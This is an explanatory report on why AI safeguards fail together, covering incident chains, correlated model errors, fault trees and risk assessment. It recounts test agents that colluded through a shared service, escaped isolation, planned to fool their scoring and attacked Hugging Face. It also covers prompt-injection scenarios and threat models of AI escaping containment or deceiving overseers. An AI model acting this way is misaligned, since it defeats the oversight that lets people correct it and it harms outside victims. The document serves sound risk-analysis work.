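Some of the safeguards in the last column are fixes the companies made afterwards, and the others are inferences from how each step worked.

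Most links in the table are trigger links, but the message board and the escape also had a common cause. OpenAI used Artifactory to supply software while keeping agents off the internet, and agents that were supposed to be isolated shared the same copy of it. When that service failed, the agents were no longer cut off from one another or from the outside.

Fixing one flaw therefore left much of the danger in place. On 27 June an alarm led OpenAI's staff to discover that agents were using Artifactory as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. Artifactory crashed on 4 July, and the next day OpenAI discovered that agents had gained administrator access to it. The company took the compromised copy of Artifactory offline, blocked the flaw, revoked a shared credential, and resumed testing on 7 July. On 8 July agents set up a new message board using folder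 names, and they soon found another flaw that let them escape.

Another trigger link began in training. The research model that caused most of the damage was trained while agents could already exchange notes and reach the internet through Artifactory. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded models for improvising ways to communicate.

OpenAI's figures allow a rough estimate of how strong one link was. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore almost 50 times as likely to be discussed there as a task that some model had solved. Time may explain part of the difference, because agents were also more likely to join the board the longer they worked.

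The agents' mistaken belief about how they were scored also played a large part. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents had worked out within hours how to produce the answers to their tasks. They held back because they expected the scoring system to read their transcripts and reject answers obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI had never implemented that check. If the agents had known, they could have cheated without attacking anyone. Instead, about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, many about how to fool the scoring system, and about 700 joined the attack. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked, whereas Hugging Face and OpenAI describe an attempt to steal the solutions.

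Hugging Face's reconstruction, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, in some 6,280 clusters. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* lists 7,677 of them on 11 July, when the agents spread through the internal systems. Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026) reports that most of the actions failed. The six steps in the table show only the path that succeeded, and if a defender had blocked one path, the agents might have tried another within minutes.

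During the response to the attack, a safeguard against one risk hindered efforts to contain another. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that its staff first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the models' safety filters blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff then switched to a model they could run on their own machines.

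### What incident collections record

These accounts run to many pages, but only a handful of incidents have one. Public collections cover far more cases in much less detail. The AI Incident Database gathers news and other reports of harm from AI and groups them by incident. Its *Report 6657* (2025), a news article about the GTG-1002 campaign, is filed under incident 1263, a single entry for about 30 attempted intrusions.

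One of the database's optional sets of labels, called Goals, Methods and Failures, lets an analyst list the technical failures that are known or likely to have contributed to an incident. An entry can list several failures, so a researcher could count how often failures appear together, but the labels don't record their order.

The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to classify incidents from the same database. Its causal categories cover whether a human or an AI caused the harm, whether the harm was intentional, and whether it arose before or after deployment. The timing category doesn't show the order of events within an incident, such as whether a jailbreak came before or after a stolen password.

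The summaries in another collection, the OECD's AI incidents monitor, are short and give little detail for reconstructing how one failure led to another. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) attributes the loss to an agent misinterpreting a routine task, but doesn't mention the token with excessive permissions, which a company with similar tools would most want to know about. OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026) attributes Grigorev's loss to "overreliance and insufficient safeguards", a description so general that it would fit most accidents.

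MITRE, a US research organisation that catalogues attackers' methods, lists the kinds of operation involved in GTG-1002, from reconnaissance to exfiltration. Such lists are useful for building attack graphs, but they don't record how often one operation led to the next.

The number of times failures occur together also depends on what counts as one incident. Anthropic's misconfiguration produced four incidents and seven runs, while OpenAI's 700 attacking agents produced one incident. A count by incident would show missing network isolation and absent safeguards occurring together four times at Anthropic, which readers might mistake for a pattern across four separate cases when it was one setup used repeatedly.

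METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, wants investigators to establish which safeguards were active and how an agent's reasoning changed during an incident, The Decoder reported. If investigators also recorded the time of each step, these details would be enough to draw most of the chains above.

### The chains that stopped early

Even perfect records of published incidents would underrepresent chains that stop early, because those seldom become public. The agents' takeover of Artifactory in June and July was a serious security failure, but OpenAI ended it before it reached another company. The public learned the details only as background to the later attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic searched for its own incidents after OpenAI's disclosure, and the first two victims it reached had noticed nothing.

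The effect on probabilities can be large. Suppose 1,000 companies use the office assistant, each with the probabilities in the earlier example. In an average year, 200 of them would have a jailbreak, 100 of those jailbreaks would lead to tool misuse, and 40 of those misuse cases would lead to data theft. Suppose the public hears about all 40 thefts, about 3 of the 60 cases that stopped at misuse, and almost none of the 100 that stopped at the jailbreak.

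| Link | True probability | Estimate from published cases |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse after a jailbreak | 50% | 43 of 43, or 100% |
| Exfiltration after misuse | 40% | 40 of 43, or 93% |

Collecting more published cases would make the estimates more precise but no less biased, as long as the same kinds of case kept becoming public. Nobody could work out the chance of a jailbreak happening in the first place either, because the data leave out the companies where nothing happened.

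Published accidents also make safeguards seem to fail together more often than they do. If an attack causes harm only after getting past three safeguards, all three failed in every harmful case. A database of such cases would show the safeguards always failing together, even if they failed independently, because it would leave out the attacks that any one of them stopped.

Some published accounts include failed attempts without showing the step at which they failed. GTG-1002 attacked roughly 30 organisations, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins but didn't report how many attacks ended at each step. These totals would fit either targets that were hard to enter or targets that were easy to enter but hard to move around in, which would call for different defences.

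Companies' internal logs are more promising because they include the runs in which nothing went wrong, much as near-miss programmes in other industries record accidents that almost happened. Six of the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's July review led to a break-in, or about one in 23,500. That is still only a rate for the whole chain, and it is specific to Anthropic's tests. The review also missed a set of runs with internet access, and Anthropic found the fourth incident among them in August.

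Researchers can learn more about a single step by rerunning a logged incident. When Anthropic restarted the internal research model from points before it had stopped by itself, it continued the attack in most cases, so the stop was less reassuring than it had looked in July. Anthropic also reran Mythos 5 with a reminder of which systems were in scope, inserted shortly before a harmful action. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, and 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. These percentages estimate conditional probabilities and include the interrupted chains, but they cover only one model in one unusual test.

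## When do different AI models and safeguards fail for the same reason?

Software engineers faced the problem of shared failures long before language models existed. In multi-version programming, separate teams write the same program from one specification. The versions run side by side, and the system compares their outputs, usually by majority vote. By the mid-1980s, Airbus had used two versions of the software that moves the A310's flaps, and the Swedish railways had used two to control signals. The extra cost made sense if the versions failed independently. Two programs that each failed once in a thousand runs would then fail together once in a million.

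*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether programs written separately to the same specification fail independently. 27 students at two American universities each wrote a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor, and were told not to discuss it with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to be included. All 27 then ran on the same million test cases, and a program failed a case if any of its 241 outputs differed from those of a trusted reference program.

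Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. If their failures were independent, we would expect two or more programs to fail together in about 126 cases, given their individual failure rates. This happened in 1,255 cases, about ten times as many, and in two of them eight programs failed at once.

The common faults turned up at both universities, so a shared classroom doesn't explain the result. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which makes no difference in exact arithmetic but does at the limited precision the program used. Others checked only one of the two angles at which three points lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson concluded only from one fairly small problem that several versions may still be more reliable than one, but less reliable than they would be if they failed independently.

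### Why strangers make the same mistakes

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already shown how this can happen to programmers who never meet. Some inputs are harder than others. Let θ(x) be the share of all possible programmers whose version would fail on input x. Two programmers picked at random then both fail on that input with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all the inputs that the system meets in use gives:

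P(both fail) = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is what the answer would be if the programs failed independently. The second measures how much difficulty varies from input to input, and it is zero only in the unrealistic case where every input is equally hard. Even programs written by strangers therefore fail independently only in that case.

The earlier example of crude and skilful attacks shows how large the second term can be. Each safeguard missed 10% of attacks overall, so if their failures were independent, two safeguards would both miss only 1%. The variance adds 5.76 percentage points, for a total of 6.76%.

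In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI agents in place of students. They combined five agent products, 23 models and three programming languages in 69 ways, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the entry test. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million cases, compared with 115 expected if they had failed independently. Among pairs of programs from different agent products that each failed at least once, 87 of 158 failed on exactly the same cases. Many of the programs made the same geometric mistake. The specification asked about the smallest circle that contains three points, but they computed the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger.

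Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) ran a much broader test in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, with 12 models, 224 programming problems and five programming languages. Taking a majority vote among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91. That was 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently, and the share fell below 30% when one model wrote all the programs. Using different models helped much more than using different programming languages or prompts.

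### Language models that agree on wrong answers

Models also often give the same wrong answers to questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models on one leaderboard to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

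Models can agree on wrong answers more often than random picking predicts because many questions have one wrong answer that is much more tempting than the rest. Tieman and Markou (2026) accounted for this in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*. For each pair among 38 models, they used the other 36 to estimate how often two wrong models would choose the same answer to a given question. On average, the pairs still agreed on wrong answers more than this baseline predicts, so tempting answers aren't the whole explanation. The reason for shared failures may not matter much to a company with two filters, because an attack that gets past both does the same damage whatever the cause.

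The trend over time is less comfortable. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, built a similarity score from the probabilities that models assign to each answer:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two unrelated models of the same accuracy would agree by chance, so a score of 0 means that two models are no more alike than chance would predict. The study sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models in its group from other developers. Scores were higher in the more accurate groups, which means that better models tended to make more similar mistakes. In a preliminary check, question difficulty explained little of this trend.

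Goel and colleagues also tested models as judges, a role similar to that of a safeguard that reads another model's output. Nine judges graded other models' free-text answers without seeing the correct ones. One Qwen judge passed 71% of the answers from a small Qwen model and 67% of those from a larger Llama model, although the Qwen model had scored lower on the multiple-choice version of the test (41%, compared with 51% for Llama). All nine judges favoured models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Replacing a judge from the same family as the model it grades with one from another developer may therefore remove only part of the bias.

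How strongly two models' errors correlate seems to depend heavily on the task, so a figure measured on exam questions may be a poor guide to how often two filters miss the same malicious email. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured the correlation between the errors of a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 forecasting questions. It was 0.74, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means perfectly in step. Human forecasters usually fall between 0.1 and 0.3. But *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini on 62 other tasks. They were the two best performers on those tasks, while the weaker models correlated at about 0.90 with one another. This is the opposite of the trend that Goel and colleagues found across 130 models, though one pair of models and 62 tasks are not enough to overturn that trend.

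### Which shared features matter

If shared features make models fail together, a buyer would want to know which ones to avoid. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) compared models from the same developer and from different developers, and Kim and colleagues estimated the effect of each feature while holding others constant.

| What two models share | What the studies found |
|---|---|
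| The model itself | Errors in repeated answers from one model correlated at 0.80, against 0.42 between different models of similar quality (Chen) |
| Developer | Agreement on wrong answers was 2 to 7 percentage points higher (Kim and colleagues); error correlation was 0.53 within a developer and 0.46 across developers on one set of tests, and 0.40 and 0.38 on a harder one (Chen) |
| Architecture | Agreement on wrong answers was about 8 points higher (Kim and colleagues) |
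| High accuracy | Agreement was about 5 points higher for each standard deviation of accuracy in either model (Kim and colleagues, first leaderboard) |
| Training data | None of these studies isolated the effect |

Using a different model helps considerably, but choosing one from a different developer seems to add surprisingly little, at least on these tests. Training data is a likely cause of the remaining shared failures, since developers draw on much of the same internet, but they rarely publish what they used. Models sold under different company names can also be closely related. Kim and colleagues found that when a Google model and a Writer model were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time, despite having no publicly stated link.

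Even a complete list of pairwise correlations can underestimate how often all models fail together. Chen gave 330 open-ended mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 developers, and every model got the same 17 wrong, or 5.2%. The pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. Because 17 is a small number, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%, but even the low end is above the prediction. No vote among the models, and no rule for choosing which one to trust, could have solved those 17 problems, so neither method could have had an error rate below 5.2% on this set.

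Checking safeguards two at a time is not enough to show how often they all fail together. Suppose three safeguards each fail half the time, and any two fail together a quarter of the time, as they would if they failed independently. All three would fail together a quarter of the time if the third fails only when the first two both fail or both work, but never if it fails only when exactly one of the first two fails.

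Multiple-choice tests can make a group of models look safer together than it is, because in a large group at least one model will usually guess the right answer. When Chen gave 52 models multiple-choice science questions, at least one model got each question right. With the answer options removed, every model failed the same 10 of 79 such questions.

### Alignment techniques with the same weak points

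The methods that developers use to make models safe may also have weaknesses in common. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, by Leonard Dung and Florian Mai, asks which conditions would defeat each of seven alignment techniques, meaning methods for getting AI systems to do what people intend. Four of the seven show the pattern:

- Human feedback: people rate a model's outputs, and training rewards the ones they prefer.
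- AI feedback: another model does the rating, following written principles.
- Debate: two models argue opposite sides in front of a judge.
- Representation engineering: researchers find and change the activity inside a model that corresponds to ideas such as honesty.

| Condition | Human feedback | AI feedback | Debate | Representation engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers won't accept much extra cost | Holds | Holds | Unclear | Holds |
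| Capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Fails | Fails | Fails | Holds |
| Models learn early to fake good behaviour | Fails | Fails | Holds | Fails |
| AI systems collude | Holds | Fails | Fails | Holds |
| Training on one narrow bad task spoils behaviour generally | Fails | Fails | Fails | Holds |
| Checking work is about as hard as doing it | Fails | Fails | Fails | Holds |
| Good behaviour in training doesn't carry over to new situations | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |

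"Fails" here means "has a real chance of failing". Human and AI feedback are cheap, and developers already use both, but they differ in only one row of the table, so adding AI feedback to human feedback gives a developer barely any more protection against these conditions. Both techniques train the model on judgements of its output, so both fail when the judgements are wrong or when the model behaves well only during training.

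Debate and representation engineering make a better pair. Debate relies on arguments that a judge can follow, while representation engineering relies on signals inside the model, and only the last condition clearly makes both fail. On this view, two techniques are usefully different when they depend on different assumptions. Dung and Mai go further, arguing that research should often favour a technique that fails in unusual conditions over a more reliable one that fails in the usual ones. For example, if one safeguard misses 10% of attacks, adding a second that independently misses 30% cuts the combined miss rate to 3%, whereas adding one that misses the same 10% leaves it unchanged.

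The table records Dung and Mai's judgement rather than test results, and they call their analysis highly exploratory. It also gives every condition the same weight, even though a shared weakness to faked good behaviour would not matter if models never learn to fake it. Nobody has shown that debate works in the most capable models, so the debate column describes how it would perform if it worked as intended.

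Eckhardt and Lee's formula supports the same advice. When two safeguards come from different methods, each has its own pattern of difficulty, and the variance term becomes a covariance, which measures whether inputs that are hard for one tend to be hard for the other. Ron and colleagues credit Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller with the argument that using different development methods can make software more dependable in this way. In the office assistant example, wording that gets past a text filter does not help get past the rule on attachments from the contracts folder. The covariance can also be negative, which means the two safeguards fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

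### Many companies, one supplier

When thousands of organisations use the same model or cloud service, a fault in it can also be a common cause of failure across all of them. This has already happened with ordinary software. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers by Microsoft's estimate, disrupting airlines, hospitals and banks on the same day.

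A shared model can also cause harm without crashing. Kim and colleagues had 20 language models score 60 CVs against job descriptions, then simulated employers that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers chose independently at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. If all the employers used the same model and the same job description, 75% would get none, because every employer would interview the same people.

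Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, so their rejections weren't necessarily mistakes. More variety among the models also wasn't always better for the employers. In a second simulation, where each employer could hire only one person, employers hired the best candidates when they used the newest models, which were more accurate but also more alike than models chosen at random. They hired the worst candidates when they all used the same randomly chosen model.

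Insurers worry that one supplier's failure will produce claims from many customers at once, a risk they call accumulation. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance a year of a €1 million AI loss. It expects to pay €10 million a year, and if the losses are independent, it will pay more than €20 million in fewer than one year in 500. Now suppose half of each company's risk comes from a model they all use. The average payout is still €10 million a year, but about once in 200 years every customer claims together and the insurer owes €1 billion. Signing up more customers of the same model would spread the independent half of the risk but make the shared half larger.

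Some insurers have responded by seeking to exclude AI-related liabilities from corporate policies. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to do this, though AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions at that point. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the newspaper that insurers could absorb a $400 million loss at one company, but not a mistake by an AI developer that caused thousands of losses at once. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for many US insurers, prepared optional exclusions for generative AI that insurers could add to general liability policies from January 2026.

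Accumulation is probably only one motive, since insurers also lack the claims history they need to set prices. An exclusion leaves the full loss with the company that uses the AI, which may have chosen the same supplier as everyone else because that supplier was the best.

### What imperfect diversity still buys

A second safeguard can still be useful when it shares some failures with the first. In the experiment by Ron and colleagues, the average program failed on 387 of the million cases, while the average group of three, deciding by majority vote, failed on 131. If the programs had failed independently, the average group would have failed on less than one. Removing two-thirds of the failures is worthwhile when an extra version costs so little.

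The worst single program failed 10,469 times, but no group of three voting together failed more than 419 times. Voting removed the mistakes that only one program made, but not those that two or more shared. It therefore protects well against one unusually bad component but poorly against a weakness that several components share.

Diversity can also reduce accuracy. Chen formed every possible group of three from 15 models and found that a simple vote was, on average, 10 percentage points less accurate than the group's best member on hard questions, because two weaker models could outvote a strong one. When the models were of similar quality, a varied group beat repeated answers from the best model by about 3 points. Safeguards in series avoid this outvoting problem because a weak check can't overrule a strong one that has already blocked a message. But a weak check can block legitimate messages,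 and staff who see too many false alarms may switch it off.

Before paying for several AI models, a buyer can look for signs that they will fail differently. Tieman and Markou compared models by how well a compression program could shrink their answers together, which picks up shared patterns in how they write. The pairs this measure rated most different had about half as much excess agreement on wrong answers as the most similar pairs. Differences in the meaning of the answers barely predicted this agreement by themselves. However, the compression measure is a weak guide to any particular pair, and the study used ordinary test questions, not attacks.

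A company that already has its safeguards can directly measure how often two of them fail on the same attacks by running the same test attacks through each and counting how many get past both. In an invented example, the assistant's incoming filter misses 100 of 1,000 test attacks, and the company is considering three outgoing checks.

| Outgoing check | Attacks it misses alone | Attacks both miss | Chance it misses what the filter missed |
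|---|---|---|---|
| Same model as the filter | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| Another developer's model | 150 | 30 | 30% |
| Rule against attachments from the contracts folder | 200 | 20 | 20% |

The first check has the best score of the three on its own but is the worst in combination with the filter. The last column shows the conditional probability that matters. To calculate it, a company needs a record of which attacks each safeguard missed, which two separate test reports don't provide.

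Such tests need repeating, partly because fixing safeguards can change how much their failures overlap. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a trade-off in which testing makes each version more reliable but may also make the versions more alike. If the company repairs both safeguards using one list of known attacks, each will improve, but the attacks that still get through may increasingly be those missing from the list.

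Testing also can't confirm very small probabilities. If 3,000 representative attacks produce no joint miss, the company can be 95% confident only that the joint rate is below about 0.1%. Ten independent layers would give a joint rate of one in ten billion, but supporting that figure would take about 30 billion attacks without a joint miss. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, similarly concluded that, for life-critical software with such low failure rates, no practical experiment can justify assuming that separately written versions fail independently.

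## What can a fault tree show about an AI accident?

When an accident is too rare to test for, nuclear and aerospace engineers estimate its probability from the probabilities of smaller failures that are easier to measure. One of their main tools is the fault tree, a diagram that works back from one unwanted event to the combinations of failures that could cause it.

### Drawing the tree

The analyst begins with the unwanted event, or "top event", and defines it precisely enough that people could later agree on whether it had happened. For the company with the office assistant, it might be "customer contracts reach an outsider this year". The analyst then works out what could directly cause that event, what could cause each of those causes, and so on. Gates join the causes to their effects. An AND gate requires all the causes to occur, while an OR gate requires at least one. The branches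 end in basic events, which are failures that the analyst can estimate directly or sees no need to divide further.

A small tree for the company looks like this in words:

- Customer contracts reach an outsider if either of these happens (OR):
  - The assistant emails them out, which takes all of the following (AND):
    - An email with hidden instructions arrives.
    - The assistant follows the instructions.
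    - The incoming filter misses the email, through a fault of its own or a blind spot in its model (OR).
    - The outgoing check misses the reply, through a fault of its own or a blind spot in its model (OR).
  - A thief finds them on a laptop, which takes both of the following (AND):
    - Someone steals a laptop that holds the contracts.
    - The laptop's disk is unencrypted.

The blind spot appears twice in the tree but is a single basic event, because the filter and the check run on the same language model.

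### Two monitors with one blind spot

Suppose each of these two monitors has a 5% chance of missing an attack through its own fault, and the attack has a 5% chance of falling in the blind spot. Each monitor then misses 1 − 0.95 × 0.95 = 9.75% of attacks. If the company tested them separately and multiplied their miss rates, it would expect both to miss 0.0975², or about 0.95%, of attacks.

To avoid this mistake, analysts reduce the tree to its minimal cut sets before calculating anything. A minimal cut set is a smallest set of basic failures that together are enough to cause the unwanted event. Here that event is both monitors failing. If F₁ and F₂ are the monitors' own faults and B is the blind spot, they both fail when:

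(F₁ or B) and (F₂ or B)

Multiplying this out gives four combinations: F₁ with F₂, F₁ with B, B with F₂, and B with itself. B is enough without any other failure, so the combinations that add a fault to it are redundant. That leaves two minimal cut sets, {B} and {F₁, F₂}, and the probability is:

P(both fail) = 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05 × 0.05 ≈ 5.2%

This is more than five times the figure you get by multiplying the monitors' separate failure rates, and almost all of it comes from the blind spot. Halving the chance of the blind spot would lower the result to 2.7%, while halving the chance of each monitor's own faults would lower it only to 5.1%.

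The whole tree has three minimal cut sets. Suppose, using new invented numbers, that the company has a 60% chance of receiving one such email this year and the assistant has a 50% chance of following it. Suppose also that there is a 10% chance that a laptop is stolen and a 5% chance that its disk is unencrypted.

| Minimal cut set | Probability |
|---|---|
| Hidden instructions, assistant follows them, blind spot | 1.5% |
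| Hidden instructions, assistant follows them, filter's own fault, check's own fault | 0.075% |
| Stolen laptop, unencrypted disk | 0.5% |

Adding the three probabilities gives just under 2.1%. The sum slightly overstates the risk because more than one cut set could occur in the same year, but the overlap is tiny when the probabilities are this small.

Overlooking the shared blind spot could also lead the company to encrypt its laptops first. With the mistaken 0.95% for the two monitors, it would estimate the probability of the assistant's route at about 0.3%, below the laptop's 0.5%. The assistant's route is actually about three times as likely as the laptop's.

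Even the corrected figure assumes that the basic events are independent, because the calculation multiplies their probabilities. The assistant runs on the same model as the monitors, so it may also be more likely to obey wording in their blind spot. If it always obeyed such wording, the probability of the first cut set would double to 3%. A fault tree accounts only for the common causes that someone has included in it. An analyst who treated "filter misses the email" and "check misses the reply" as basic events would get 0.95% again, even with correct arithmetic.

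### Following an accident forwards

An event tree works forward from one starting event through the successes and failures that may follow. For the assistant, the starting event could be the email arriving. The probability of each branch depends on what has already happened.

| What follows the email | Probability | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Filter catches it | 90.3% | The assistant never reads it |
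| Filter misses it, assistant ignores it | 4.9% | No harm |
| Filter misses it, assistant obeys, check blocks the reply | 2.3% | A near miss |
| Filter misses it, assistant obeys, check misses the reply | 2.6% | The contracts reach an outsider |

The outgoing check misses 9.75% of all attacks but 54% of those that have already passed the filter, because more than half of those got through the blind spot that the filter and the check share. An analyst who put 9.75% on the last branch of this diagram would again be treating the two failures as independent.

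An event tree can have many endings, so it can distinguish a near miss from a leak, or a leak that staff notice within minutes from one that lasts for months. A fault tree has only one top event, but it can show in detail why a particular safeguard fails. Analysts often combine the two. In the usual arrangement, described by Touzet and colleagues, the event tree follows the accident from one safeguard to the next, and a fault tree for each gives the probability that the safeguard will fail.

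According to a review of open problems by Jackson and colleagues, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1975 Reactor Safety Study was the first large-scale application of both methods, though it invented neither. In such a study, the starting event might be a loss of the coolant that keeps the reactor from overheating. The event tree then traces what happens as each safety system or operator action succeeds or fails, ending in outcomes such as a safe shutdown or a damaged core. This let analysts calculate a frequency for accidents too rare to count, although the results were not necessarily accurate.

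A bow-tie diagram joins a fault tree and an event tree at the unwanted event. The fault tree on the left shows the event's causes, and the event tree on the right shows its consequences. The diagram also shows safeguards, with those meant to prevent the event on the left and those meant to limit the damage on the right.

### A tree of routes to catastrophe

Researchers have also drawn fault trees for much larger accidents. Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, chose as their top event a global catastrophe caused by an AI significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects. Their tree covers scenarios in which people build a "seed" AI that repeatedly improves itself until it can overpower humanity. It has six conditions near the top, all of which must hold:

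- Self-improvement of this kind can produce a superintelligence.
- Someone builds a seed AI.
- Containment fails.
- People fail to make the AI's goals safe.
- The AI doesn't make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters it from acting on them.

Removing any one of the six conditions would prevent this kind of catastrophe. Carlsmith's later argument, with its six premises, has a similar form. But Barrett and Baum's tree also branches below the six conditions, and its OR gates include alternative routes that a single chain would leave out. For example, a seed AI could have a new design, or it could be an emulation of a human brain, which would require scanning the brain, translating the scan into digital form and running the result. Many of the OR gates also have an "other" branch for unlisted routes.

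The tree contains no probabilities, and in places Barrett and Baum did not know which gate to use. They list four kinds of safety measure that developers could build into a seed AI: safe goals, stable goals, openness to correction during self-improvement, and any other measure. One of these might be enough, or a developer might need all four, so the gate that joins their failures is marked "AND/OR?".

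To illustrate, suppose each of the four measures has a 20% chance of failing, independently of the others. If one working measure is enough, the AI is unsafe only when all four fail, with a probability of 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. If all four are necessary, a single failure makes the AI unsafe, and the probability is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%. A more precise estimate than 20% would do little to narrow that gap. Barrett and Baum suggest working through every combination of gates, perhaps assigning a probability to each.

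Ordinary prose can easily blur the distinction between "and" and "or". Barrett and Baum write that containment fails if limits on self-improvement fail "or" if containment of the resulting superintelligence fails, but their next sentence describes the same step with "and". If each failure had an independent 10% chance, the chance that containment fails would be 19% with "or" and 1% with "and". Only "and" fits their definition of containment, because either barrier would be enough to stop the AI from gaining control.

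### Probabilistic risk assessment for AI

Nuclear engineers use fault and event trees as part of a larger procedure called probabilistic risk assessment, which also covers how to find hazards and how to handle uncertainty. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, turned that procedure into a framework and a workbook for AI systems. Assessors look for hazards in four categories:

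- Capabilities, such as planning or reasoning.
- Domain knowledge, such as expertise in biology or cybersecurity.
- Affordances, meaning the access and surroundings that let a system act, such as an internet connection.
- Impact domains, meaning the people, institutions and ecosystems that could suffer harm.

Assessors imagine each item at its highest plausible level, with everything else unchanged, and look for harms that become possible. They consider harms from competence, where the system succeeds at something harmful, and from incompetence, where it does a useful task badly. Some of the worst cases may involve both, such as an agent that plans skilfully but doesn't understand its plan's side effects.

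Assessors then trace the routes from hazard to harm in both directions. They can use event trees to work forwards from a feature of the system and fault trees to work backwards from a harm. One of the framework's examples resembles the office assistant. A system adds an outside document to its knowledge base, and the document contains hidden instructions. The system later retrieves them while answering a routine query and forwards private data to someone who shouldn't have it.

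The framework also lists "propagation operators", which are ways a risk can spread or grow from one step to the next. In "accumulation", small harms add up to a large one. "Correlation" covers harms that arise when many copies or users make similar decisions, and that a test of one copy would not reveal. The operators are prompts for finding scenarios and have no formulas. For example, an assessor who applied "correlation" to the blind spot would consider every other customer of the same model as well as the company's own monitors.

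Assessors place each scenario in a likelihood band instead of giving an exact probability. Most bands cover a factor of ten, such as 1% to 10%. Assessors then use a table to combine the band with one of six severity levels, which gives a risk level from 0 to 9. Bands avoid false precision, but assessors can still choose the wrong band if they miss a common cause. The corrected estimate for the company, 2.1%, falls in the 1% to 10% band, while the estimate without the shared blind spot, about 0.8%, falls in the band below.

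Within a scenario, the framework handles trigger links correctly, because assessors multiply conditional probabilities along the chain. It does less to combine scenarios. Its summary report card gives the highest risk level in each group, so that milder scenarios can't dilute the worst one. But ten scenarios with a 5% chance each would then get the same level as one of them, even if they were independent, which would make the chance of at least one much higher. Another table counts the scenarios at each level but doesn't show whether they tend to happen together. For groups of related scenarios, Wisakanto and colleagues suggest a Bayesian network, which can represent the links between them.

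### A narrow interval around a large unknown

A preprint posted in June 2026 went further and calculated a single probability that humans lose control of advanced AI by 2070. It used a bow-tie with six threats on the left, including power-seeking, deception by AI systems and malicious misuse. Each threat has a starting probability and two or three safeguards, each with its own chance of failing. For deception, the most likely values were:

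0.20 × 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.45 = 2.7%

The first number is the chance that the threat arises. The others are the chances that each safeguard fails: training the AI to accept correction, monitoring it, and other alignment techniques. Adding the results for all six threats gives the chance of losing control.

The preprint took its inputs from published expert estimates, each with a low, a most likely and a high value. It then used a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeated the calculation 1,000 times with inputs drawn at random from their ranges. The median result was 12.8%, and 90% of the results lay between 11.3% and 14.4%.

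That interval is surprisingly narrow, given that the preprint reports a survey in which experts' answers to the question ranged from 10% to 80%. It is narrow because the simulation draws the inputs independently. Each run uses 23 inputs on the left side of the bow-tie, and when some are too high, others are usually too low, so the errors largely cancel. Real errors may not cancel, because someone who is too optimistic about one safeguard is probably too optimistic about others, and the experts consulted may share a mistake. The total is about 4% with every input at the low end of its range and about 30% with every input at the high end.

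The interval therefore describes how much the model's result changes when its inputs vary as its author specified. It doesn't measure the model's accuracy. More runs of the simulation would locate the ends of the interval more exactly, but no number of runs can reveal a missing threat, a badly chosen range or safeguards that fail together. The preprint acknowledges that it assumes independent safeguards and may underestimate correlated failures.

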